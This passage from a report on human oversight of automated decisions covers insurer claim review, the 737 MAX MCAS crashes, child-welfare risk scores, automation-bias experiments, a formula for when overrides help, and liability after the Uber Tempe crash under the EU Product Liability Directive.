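| Arizona | July 2026 | A medical director must review each refusal individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation |

A rule that only requires a doctor's decision would not have stopped PxDx, because a doctor signed the refusals. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing the problem, since signing 50 claims at once is hard to describe as individual review. California's law also helps, because a tool that compares only two codes ignores most of the patient's history. None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many refusals a doctor may sign in a day. A regulator would need the insurer's records to tell a quick but genuine review from a signature given without one.

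The laws also contain little about pressure on the reviewer. A physician with a 1% target could meet the requirement to decide personally and still follow the prediction every time. Arizona's requirement of independent judgement gives a regulator the best argument against such a target, though it does not mention targets.

State insurance law generally does not cover plans that large employers fund themselves. Federal law governs Medicare Advantage, so California's rule would not have protected the patients in the UnitedHealth case. Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. The Medicare agency has said that a predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending coverage.

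### Boeing's 737 MAX

The pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX had more direct power over an automatic system than any of these reviewers, though the system was conventional software, not AI. One function, MCAS, could push the nose down by adjusting the horizontal tail. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control column, or cut off the electric trim with two switches between their seats.

In October 2018, the crew of Lion Air flight 610 felt the control column shake, saw conflicting readings of speed and altitude, and found the nose repeatedly dropping without knowing why. An automated function called MCAS was pushing the nose down, but Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual with the US regulator's agreement. The crew also did not know that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors,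 but the alert meant to warn when they disagreed did not work on most of the fleet.

The captain corrected the nose more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The aircraft crashed soon afterwards, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157.

Boeing had assumed that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because its failure would look like a fault they already had a procedure for. The Lion Air aircraft's previous flight gives this some support, since a crew with an extra pilot in the cockpit cut off the trim and landed safely. But Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

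Knowing about MCAS was not enough to prevent the second crash. Boeing had told airlines about it after the first crash, and the Ethiopian crew cut off the electric trim. By then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel far enough to bring the nose up. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The pilots died with their passengers. Regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide, and it stayed grounded for 20 months in the United States. Boeing dismissed its chief executive and in 2021 agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation to airlines, to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the regulator. A jury acquitted the only person charged, a former chief technical pilot. A judge dismissed the charge against Boeing in November 2025 at the government's request, after a long dispute over whether the company had kept to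 the settlement. Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and activate only once, so that safety no longer depended so heavily on a pilot's quick diagnosis.

### Four causes of nominal oversight

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, argue that people who oversee benefits systems need relevant information, training, time and the actual power to overturn a decision. Oversight can be nominal because an organisation withholds information, or because a reviewer does not read it, lacks time or lacks power. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing about another.

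One sign that inputs were withheld is that even a diligent overseer with an afternoon to investigate could not have found out what the system relied on. The Dutch reviewers, the Lion Air crew and the lender that bought only a score from SCHUFA were all in this position. Telling such people to be more careful achieves little. Whoever controls the system has to disclose what it uses, or someone who can see all the cases together has to look for faults on the reviewers' behalf.

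PxDx is the clearest example of overseers not reading information available to them, if ProPublica's account is right that Cigna's doctors were not opening the files they had. Giving those doctors more information would not have helped. An insurer could instead record which documents a doctor opens before refusing a claim, and have a second doctor re-examine a sample of the refusals.

The main allegation about nH Predict is that employees had no real power to depart from its output. A rule that allows employees to disagree is weak evidence that they could, so it is better to ask what happened to those who disagreed often. The Dutch reviewers could reject the model's flags, and did so in at least 30% of cases, but they could not forgive a small error because of the law and the department's strict reading of it. The Ethiopian crew's limit was physical, because the manual control no longer worked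 well enough at that speed.

Both 737 MAX crews had little time to diagnose the fault while they struggled to keep the aircraft in the air. Lack of time may also explain why Cigna's doctors did not open the files. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. To have every file read, Cigna would have needed far more doctors or far fewer claims to review. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, told ProPublica in 2024 that managers had pressed her to work faster, which the company denies. Her account concerned other reviews, so it does not show whether the doctors using PxDx lacked time or simply had no reason to look.

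| Case | Main cause | Other causes | How firm is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Inputs withheld | Little power to forgive small errors | Official findings and the ministry's own account |
| PxDx | Inputs available but unread | Possibly no time | Journalists' reports of internal records; Cigna disputes them |
| nH Predict | No real power to depart from the output | Method partly hidden | Journalists' reports and a lawsuit; UnitedHealth denies them |
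| 737 MAX | Inputs withheld in the first crash | No time; too little physical control in the second | Official accident investigations |

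## How often do people catch an AI system's errors?

The Dutch reviewers could not tell why a model had flagged a family. Staff at the child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also worked with a risk score, but they could look up the records behind it. A software fault gave some families the wrong score, so researchers could later check how often staff had followed it despite having access to the right information.

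### A faulty score in Allegheny County

When someone calls the hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing its workers a score from 1 to 20. Two statistical models calculated the score from administrative records on the children and adults involved, such as past contact with welfare services and the criminal courts. The models estimated the risk that the county would later remove a child from home or receive another report. If the removal score reached 18, the screen labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decide against investigating such a call, but only if a supervisor agreed, so workers did not have full override authority for those calls.

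The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. The calculation could therefore leave out a family's past contact with services, although workers could still find it in the county's data system. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the models should have produced, using decisions up to December 2017.

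Workers ordered an investigation for 57% of calls where the fault wrongly triggered the mandatory label, compared with 66% of all calls with the label, so they rejected wrong labels only somewhat more often than right ones. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls that showed a score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

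There is little evidence on wrong labels. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova reanalysed the data in 2022, in a longer paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and counted only 41 referrals with a wrong label. With so few cases, chance alone could move the 57% by about 15 percentage points in either direction. They found weak evidence of automation bias in how workers responded to the label, and much stronger evidence that workers had avoided the opposite mistake of overlooking children whose scores were too low.

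The researchers could also partly predict the fault's effect from other features of the case, so the calls whose scores were too low may have been more serious in ways that any worker would have noticed. Later events support the workers' decisions. Among the calls they investigated in the 11–15 range, the county later provided services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

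Neither analysis shows that the workers noticed the fault. They may instead have judged the call and the family's history for themselves. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had learned to do this before the score existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. The screen did not explain the score. With an explanation, workers might have noticed the missing history, or they might have concluded that they did not need to open the original records.

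### Later studies of child protection

The Allegheny findings concern a simple model that the county used a decade ago. Newer field studies cover similar tools elsewhere, and one measured what happened to the children. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children in a Colorado county to two groups between November 2020 and March 2022. The team deciding whether to investigate could see a risk score for only one of the groups. The score summarised the family's past records and did not account for the new allegation.

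Children in the group with scores had 29% fewer injury-related hospitalisations, a fall of six percentage points. The teams made better choices about which families to investigate, without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score talked more about who had custody and what had changed recently, and suggest that the score saved the teams effort in piecing together the family's history.

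The trial also provides some evidence that people who knew about a high score could usually tell when it was safe to disregard it. Among children who scored 20 but whom teams decided not to investigate, those whose teams had not seen the score later suffered much more harm than average. Those whose teams had seen it fared about as well as other children whom the county did not investigate. The difference between the two groups was large but only marginally significant.

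Grimon and Mills could not test whether the algorithm would have done better on its own, because state law sets its own conditions for an investigation. They instead estimated how it would have done, assuming that no child would have been harmed by its decisions not to investigate. Under this assumption, which favors the algorithm, people using the score did at least as well as the algorithm, although the estimate was imprecise. The hospital results come from children referred in the trial's first year. The researchers had not planned this restriction in advance, but the main results also held for the full sample.

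Caseworkers in Douglas County, also in Colorado, made much less use of a similar score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied recordings of 41 meetings that covered 207 referrals. Only some of the teams could see the score. The researchers found two decisions that a score had changed. In one, a team had decided not to investigate an allegation of physical abuse, but reconsidered an unexplained injury after seeing a score of 16.

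Caseworkers dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative. When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old events. Some of these explanations were sound, since the tool did not use information from the current report. But several caseworkers wrongly thought that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, when this tool did not use criminal records. Nobody in the recordings questioned a score that matched the team's view. The researchers did not track what happened to the children, so they could not say whether the teams were right to ignore the scores.

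The two counties may differ partly because teams saw the score at different times. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams heard the allegation, consulted the score, and then deliberated. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to form a view before looking at the score. That order keeps the score from influencing their initial view, but it also gives them a view to defend when they see it.

In a third county, in the western United States, a score had small effects that faded. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, report that it made teams somewhat less likely to investigate low-risk families, mostly in the first months. They also report that following the score would have predicted removals from home better than the staff's decisions did. However, the tool was built to predict removals, while the staff had to decide whether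 a new allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. Vaithianathan has led the development of such tools.

The study's design is also weak. Only morning teams could see the score, so the researchers compared them with afternoon teams. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of referrals and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk was the same. This suggests that the sessions differed in other ways. The abstract describes a comparison of how the two groups changed after the launch, but according to the discussion of limitations, unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible.

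### Experiments with wrong advice

Researchers rarely know the right decision in the field, but in a laboratory they can choose cases with a known answer and plant errors. Participants in these experiments were mostly worse at catching errors than people in Allegheny County, even though they had the evidence in front of them.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion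 was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists graded 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

Every reader could see the whole image, so withheld information cannot explain the result. But Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare the readers' performance with and without AI, so the experiment does not show how often the same people would have erred alone. Users on a real ward would also soon stop trusting a product that was wrong in 30% of cases.

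Wrong advice can affect where people look. In an eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists looked less often and for less time at cancers that the AI had missed. The median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. A reader in this position has barely examined the evidence, so she has not weighed it before deferring to the AI.

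Experience also helped in an experiment on brain scans. According to *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged scans, on some of which an AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these falsely marked scans as normal in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's help, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them as normal in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI.

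An overseer may see an explanation of what influenced an AI system's output and still not realise that the system relied on the wrong thing. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested explanations with 457 hospital clinicians, who diagnosed patients with sudden breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without help. A normal model raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, or four if it also explained its output by highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced it. When the researchers used deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, accuracy fell by 11 points without the highlighting and nine points with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

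These results predate most current systems, which can give reasons in fluent prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that such language worsens automation bias by sounding more certain than the evidence allows, but found no study that had tested this directly. Trials with language models show that the bias persists. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues trained 44 physicians in the use of AI, then gave them diagnostic advice from a language model. Physicians who received only correct advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73%.

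*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee radiologists in a breast imaging simulation. Misleading AI output nearly halved early-stage trainees' diagnostic accuracy on cancers, while advanced trainees, who had completed a placement in breast imaging, did about as well as before. The early-stage trainees also struggled to grade cancers when the advice was correct, so part of the problem was a lack of skill, which a warning about AI would not have fixed.

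People outside medicine also followed bad advice. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, tested human oversight in hiring and lending with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, others from a discriminatory one. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They often disagreed with the system, but this did not remove the discrimination. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions but did not eliminate it, so changing the system helped in a way that human review had not.

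In a University of Washington experiment, participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without advice and then with simulated AI advice of varying bias. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices came to reflect the bias in the advice. Such bias is hard to catch in a single case because rejecting one qualified applicant may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only across many decisions.

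Accountability may make people more careful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study from 2000 in which people who had to answer to others showed less automation bias. Dratsch told RSNA, a society of radiologists, that feeling accountable for one's decisions can help. The experiments described here did not test whether a real risk of consequences would have led people to catch more errors.

### When does overriding reduce errors?

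Catching errors is only half of an overseer's task. She must also leave correct outputs alone, and there are usually many more of those.

Suppose a system errs at rate *e*. The overseer turns a share *h* of its wrong outputs into right ones, and a share *f* of its right outputs into wrong ones. The error rate after her review is

*e* − *e·h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

Her review therefore reduces errors only if *e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*. The left side is the errors she removes, and the right side is the errors she adds.

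A system with a hypothetical error rate of 5% that makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions gets 500 wrong and 9,500 right. An overseer who reverses 10% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones corrects 50 errors and creates 950, so the total rises to 1,400. She would have done better to approve everything without looking, which would have left the total at 500. Another overseer, who reverses 60% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, corrects 300 errors and creates 190, so the total falls to 390.

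If the system improves until it errs in only 1% of cases, the second overseer does more harm than good. She corrects 60 of its 100 errors but spoils 198 of its 9,900 correct outputs, which leaves 238 errors instead of 100. Her judgement is as good as before, but there are fewer errors for her to find. Dividing the condition by *e·f* gives *h/f* > (1 − *e*)/*e*, so as the system improves, the rate at which she corrects errors has to be higher relative to the rate at which she spoils correct outputs.

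| System's error rate | *h* must be more than | If *h* = 60%, *f* must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 times *f* | 15% |
| 5% | 19 times *f* | 3.2% |
| 1% | 99 times *f* | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 999 times *f* | 0.06% |

If overseers reject good and bad advice at the same rate, *h* equals *f*, and their review helps only when the system is wrong more than half the time. The hiring and lending staff may have been close to this, since they followed the discriminatory system as often as the fair one.

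Of the 40 later suggestions in the mammography experiment, 12 were wrong, so a reader who followed them all would have made 12 errors. The next table gives a rough calculation for real readers, applying each group's accuracy to the 12 wrong suggestions and the 28 right ones. Moderately experienced readers were correct 81.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 24.8% of the time when it was wrong.

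| Readers | Wrong suggestions corrected | Right suggestions spoiled | Errors in 40 mammograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (follow every suggestion) | 0% | 0% | 12 |
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 11.5 |

Only the very experienced mammogram readers improved on the AI's suggestions, and only slightly, even though the suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. If the AI had been wrong less than 28% of the time, their review would have made the results worse. The numbers would be different in a real screening programme, because most of its mammograms show no cancer and are easier to grade.

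The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful. If each error that the overseer corrects would have done *R* times as much harm as each error she creates, her review reduces harm when *R·e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*. The overseer who reversed 10% of all decisions would reduce harm if *R* were above 19. *R* could be that high for a call worker who sometimes orders an unnecessary visit but occasionally finds a child in serious danger, though probably not for a clerk who reverses routine decisions in both directions.

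### The case against overriding

In some tasks, AI systems are now so much more accurate than the people who might review them that the condition is very hard to meet. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

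The 21 physicians, all generalists, scored 19.9%, but The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that they could not use search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The gap of about 65 points therefore probably overstates the system's advantage over a doctor in ordinary practice.

With a system that is right 85% of the time, a doctor has to correct wrong diagnoses at almost six times the rate at which she spoils right ones (85/15 ≈ 5.7) to avoid lowering accuracy. If she could correct 20% of the system's wrong diagnoses, she would lower accuracy by spoiling more than about 3.5% of its right ones. If textbooks and colleagues helped her correct 40%, the limit would be about 7%. If she always preferred her own unaided opinion, and did as well as the physicians in the study, accuracy would fall to about 20%.

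The study does not show that doctors would do this. It tested physicians and the system separately, so it did not measure how often physicians would reject the system's answer after seeing it. People can often recognise a correct diagnosis they would not have thought of, so *f* might be low. But in the mammography experiment, readers departed from correct suggestions almost a fifth of the time.

Experienced professionals in other fields can make decisions worse by overriding an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% performed better than the algorithm. Fogliato and colleagues cite studies of retail pricing and stock control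 in which human overrides reduced overall performance, although some managers improved on the software by accounting for costs that it left out.

On accuracy alone, it is hard to justify giving every professional the same freedom to override every output. When a system and its overseer have the same information, and the system has a record of being right far more often, an organisation may reduce errors by limiting overrides to people whose past overrides have helped. It could also require a second opinion before an override takes effect, though the overseer could then no longer override individual decisions alone.

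### What average accuracy leaves out

An error rate is an average, but a system's errors are often concentrated in certain cases. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases, and a data fault affects 200 of them. It gets half of those 200 wrong and 1% of the other 9,800, which makes 198 errors, or about 2%. An overseer who corrects 40% of wrong outputs and wrongly changes 2% of right ones would raise the total to about 315 if she reviewed every case. If she reviewed only the 200 affected cases, she would correct 40 errors and create two, reducing the total to 160. Whether her review helps therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can tell her where the system is weak.

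Errors can also repeat across organisations. If 500 hospitals buy the same model, a blind spot affects patients in all of them, whereas 500 doctors working separately are less likely to make the same mistake. This is an argument for keeping human judgement that does not depend on the model, even if it is less accurate on average. Doctors provide less protection when they learn from the model or defer to it, because they start to make the same errors.

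Accuracy tests normally assume that the inputs are correct. In a simulated case, a test result belongs to the right patient and the answer to a question is true. In Allegheny County the models worked as designed, but the database gave them zeros in place of the missing history. Improving the models' average accuracy on clean data would not have restored that history. The workers could compensate because they had another source of information. The Dutch reviewers had no other source for the model's reasons, and the Lion Air crew had none for what the faulty sensor was measuring.

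Other facts never reach the system. The child protection tools in Colorado did not use the current allegation. Grimon and Mills explain that a child with no previous contact with the authorities would tend to receive a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history might score highly even if the new complaint did not amount to abuse or neglect. Caseworkers in Douglas County sometimes decided not to investigate because the family was already in contact with a social worker or counsellor.

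Such facts also affect what counts as an error. Workers in Allegheny County rejected 43% of the wrong mandatory labels and about 34% of the right ones. If every rejection of a right label were a mistake, their overrides would be harmful under the formula unless more than 44% of labels were wrong. But a right label meant only that the models had correctly calculated the risk from past records. A worker who rejected one because the caller had described something trivial may have made the better decision. The formula is reliable only if someone can judge each outcome by the purpose of the decision instead of by the system's prediction.

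This advantage may shrink, since a newer system could process a transcript of the call or collect the caller's answers to questions. It would then have more of the worker's information, and the worker would have fewer good reasons to disagree with it. She would still need a source that the system does not control, such as a visit to the family, to discover that a record or transcript was wrong.

Stopping a whole system requires different evidence from reversing one output. The formula counts single reversals, and an overseer who does poorly on those may still be right to report that something has gone wrong. Workers in Allegheny County compensated for many scores that were too low, but neither paper reports that they identified the cause. While the fault went unidentified, workers had to find the missing history separately for each call.

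## Who pays when a supervised AI system causes harm?

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the car's safety driver, could take control at any moment by braking or steering. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, but only Vasquez faced criminal charges.

### The Tempe crash

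The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software registered | Signal to the driver |
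|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's path | None |
| 1.2 | A bicycle directly ahead: an emergency | None |
| 0.2 | A collision it could no longer prevent | An alarm |

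Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where the object had been, so it could not work out that Herzberg was crossing. Uber's engineers had not designed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk. In an emergency, it also delayed braking for one second, which Uber had added so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently.

Uber had set Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off in self-driving mode, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and their braking commands could conflict. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, assuming perfect sensors. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

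Vasquez could see the road without the software's classifications. In a test at the scene four days later, a police officer could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last such glance began six seconds before impact and lasted five. She said she had been using the system's tablet, but it recorded no input from her, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip.

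The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risk poorly, supervising its drivers too little and failing to guard against the inattention that comes from watching a reliable machine. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its managers rarely checked the in-car video, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash.

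The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so a prosecutor from another county reviewed the case. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber ended its testing in Arizona. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. According to BusinessLive (2023), she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* raises the question of whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in her situation. Nobody could have responded to an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, but her job was to watch the road whether or not an alarm sounded.

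### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the crash as an example of a wider pattern, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, while a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense. Soon after the crash, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but would not rule out charges against the driver.

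Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients sued its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and by the time the public learned of the accidents, nearly two years after the first one, investigators had already traced the error to the software. Elish expects operators to be blamed for a system's failure mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents, when people look for a cause before anyone has examined the system.

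The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea only in part. Vasquez had a clear view and full authority to override the system, and she was not doing what Uber paid her to do. But Uber had designed a job that required unbroken attention for hours, then removed both the second person and the backup brakes. Elish writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and the law has several ways to hold the company behind the operator liable.

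### Four routes to liability

Suppose the sepsis software from earlier fails to raise an alert, the ward doctor also misses the signs, and the patient dies. The family may be able to use more than one of these routes.

| Route | Who pays | What someone must show | Position of an adviser on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional negligence | The doctor, usually through insurance or an indemnity scheme | Care below a reasonable professional standard, which caused the harm | Seldom owes the patient a duty, but may owe the company careful advice under a contract |
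| Employer's liability | The hospital | A negligent act by an employee at work, or the hospital's own negligence, such as failing to train staff | The company normally answers for an adviser on its staff, but not for an outside consultant |
| Product liability | The manufacturer, and sometimes an importer or supplier | A defect that caused the harm | Not liable for advice alone |
| Regulatory penalties | The organisation that broke the rule | A breach, whether or not it hurt anyone | Normally not covered by the rule |

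Negligence depends on what a reasonable professional could have known. If the ward doctor could not have learned that the software had no blood count for this patient, she may not be negligent for trusting it, although she could still be negligent for ignoring the patient's fever. If she is not negligent, the family would have to seek compensation from the hospital or the manufacturer. Fines do not help the family, because they go to the state. Fines under the EU AI Act also apply to organisations, not to the employees who oversee a system.

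An adviser is well protected on all four routes. Criminal law can offer similar protection, since the Park doctrine in the United States holds executives responsible for violations they had the power to prevent. This protection makes sense when the company was free to reject the advice, but it is harder to defend when the company always follows it, because the adviser who in practice chose the alert threshold then answers to nobody outside the company.

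### The Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from a defective product even if they were not at fault, and it counts software as a product. The preamble, in the Council's text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), specifies that software includes AI systems and online services, and that a provider under the AI Act counts as a manufacturer. EU countries must apply the directive from 9 December 2026.

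A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses by a user who is not concentrating. A manufacturer that relies on a tired doctor to catch its software's errors would therefore struggle to argue that her tiredness was unforeseeable. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, failed to do so. A sepsis alert is such a product, although one missed case would not prove it defective.

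The manufacturer's liability is not reduced because someone else also made a mistake. If a software defect and the doctor's mistake both contributed to the death, the family can claim the full amount from the manufacturer. This is the directive's main answer to the moral crumple zone, but it protects the family more than the doctor, because national law may still let the manufacturer recover part of the money from her or the hospital.

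The family must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several steps.

1. If the family presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The preamble gives the example of a product without the logging that the law requires.
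3. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. If proof is still excessively difficult, for instance because the technology is complex, the family need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. In court, a patient's family may still obtain test results and logs that the doctor never saw on the ward.

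Advisers are not among those liable. The preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so a physician who recommends a threshold has not supplied one. She could be liable if she sold the company a scoring module that became part of the software, because makers of defective components are liable too. Anyone who presents themselves as a product's manufacturer by putting their name or trademark on it is also liable. A hospital may therefore be liable if it lets a company sell the software under the hospital's own brand, though probably not if it only lets the company credit its doctors with training the software.

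The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and each country has to write them into its own law. The law firm Covington (2025), in a survey updated in August 2026, found that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so and that eight other countries had published bills. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reports that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament five days before the deadline. If a country is late, a patient there generally cannot sue a private company under the directive itself. Countries also differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Nine countries in the survey keep that defence, but Finland's bill omits it.

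### Harm that the directive does not cover

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. It also covers the loss of private data, as Nicolas (2026) points out to app users in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. Purely financial loss and discrimination do not qualify on their own. If a council wrongly refused a tenant housing benefit because of a faulty score, the tenant would have no claim under the directive, and neither would most of the Dutch parents.

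People harmed by a supervised AI system usually have to prove that someone was at fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help them. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's harmful output. The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, found no successor as of September 2026.

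Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) notes that it now extends to harm during testing, before a company sells anything. Product liability is uncertain in such cases because a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A company whose test vehicle killed someone in Europe might try that defence, though using the vehicle on public roads for business could count as putting it into service. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to bring the rules back.

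### Doctors as liability sinks

Tom Lawton and colleagues warned in a 2024 article that clinicians risk becoming "liability sinks" for AI. In their account, the clinician makes the final decision on a treatment the system recommends, so a harmed patient sues her or her employer. She may have been unable to check the recommendation, and recovering the money from the developer may be difficult. The EU directive would not help her in Great Britain, where it does not apply.

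Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, and experiments suggest that AI can weaken a doctor's legal position. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The accounts differed only in the information they included about AI. Participants judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

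| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was used | 56% | 65% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 73% | 79% |
| The same, with the AI's rate of false alarms | 49% | 73% |

Participants were much more likely to side against the radiologist when the AI had found the abnormality the radiologist missed, but an AI that had also missed it gave the radiologist no clear protection. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms removed the disadvantage of having missed what the AI found in the brain-bleed case, but in the cancer case the effect was small enough to be due to chance. The participants read a summary without hearing witnesses or deliberating, so the percentages do not predict verdicts. They suggest, though, that radiologists have a legal reason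 to go along with an alarm they believe is false, which leads to unnecessary scans and biopsies.

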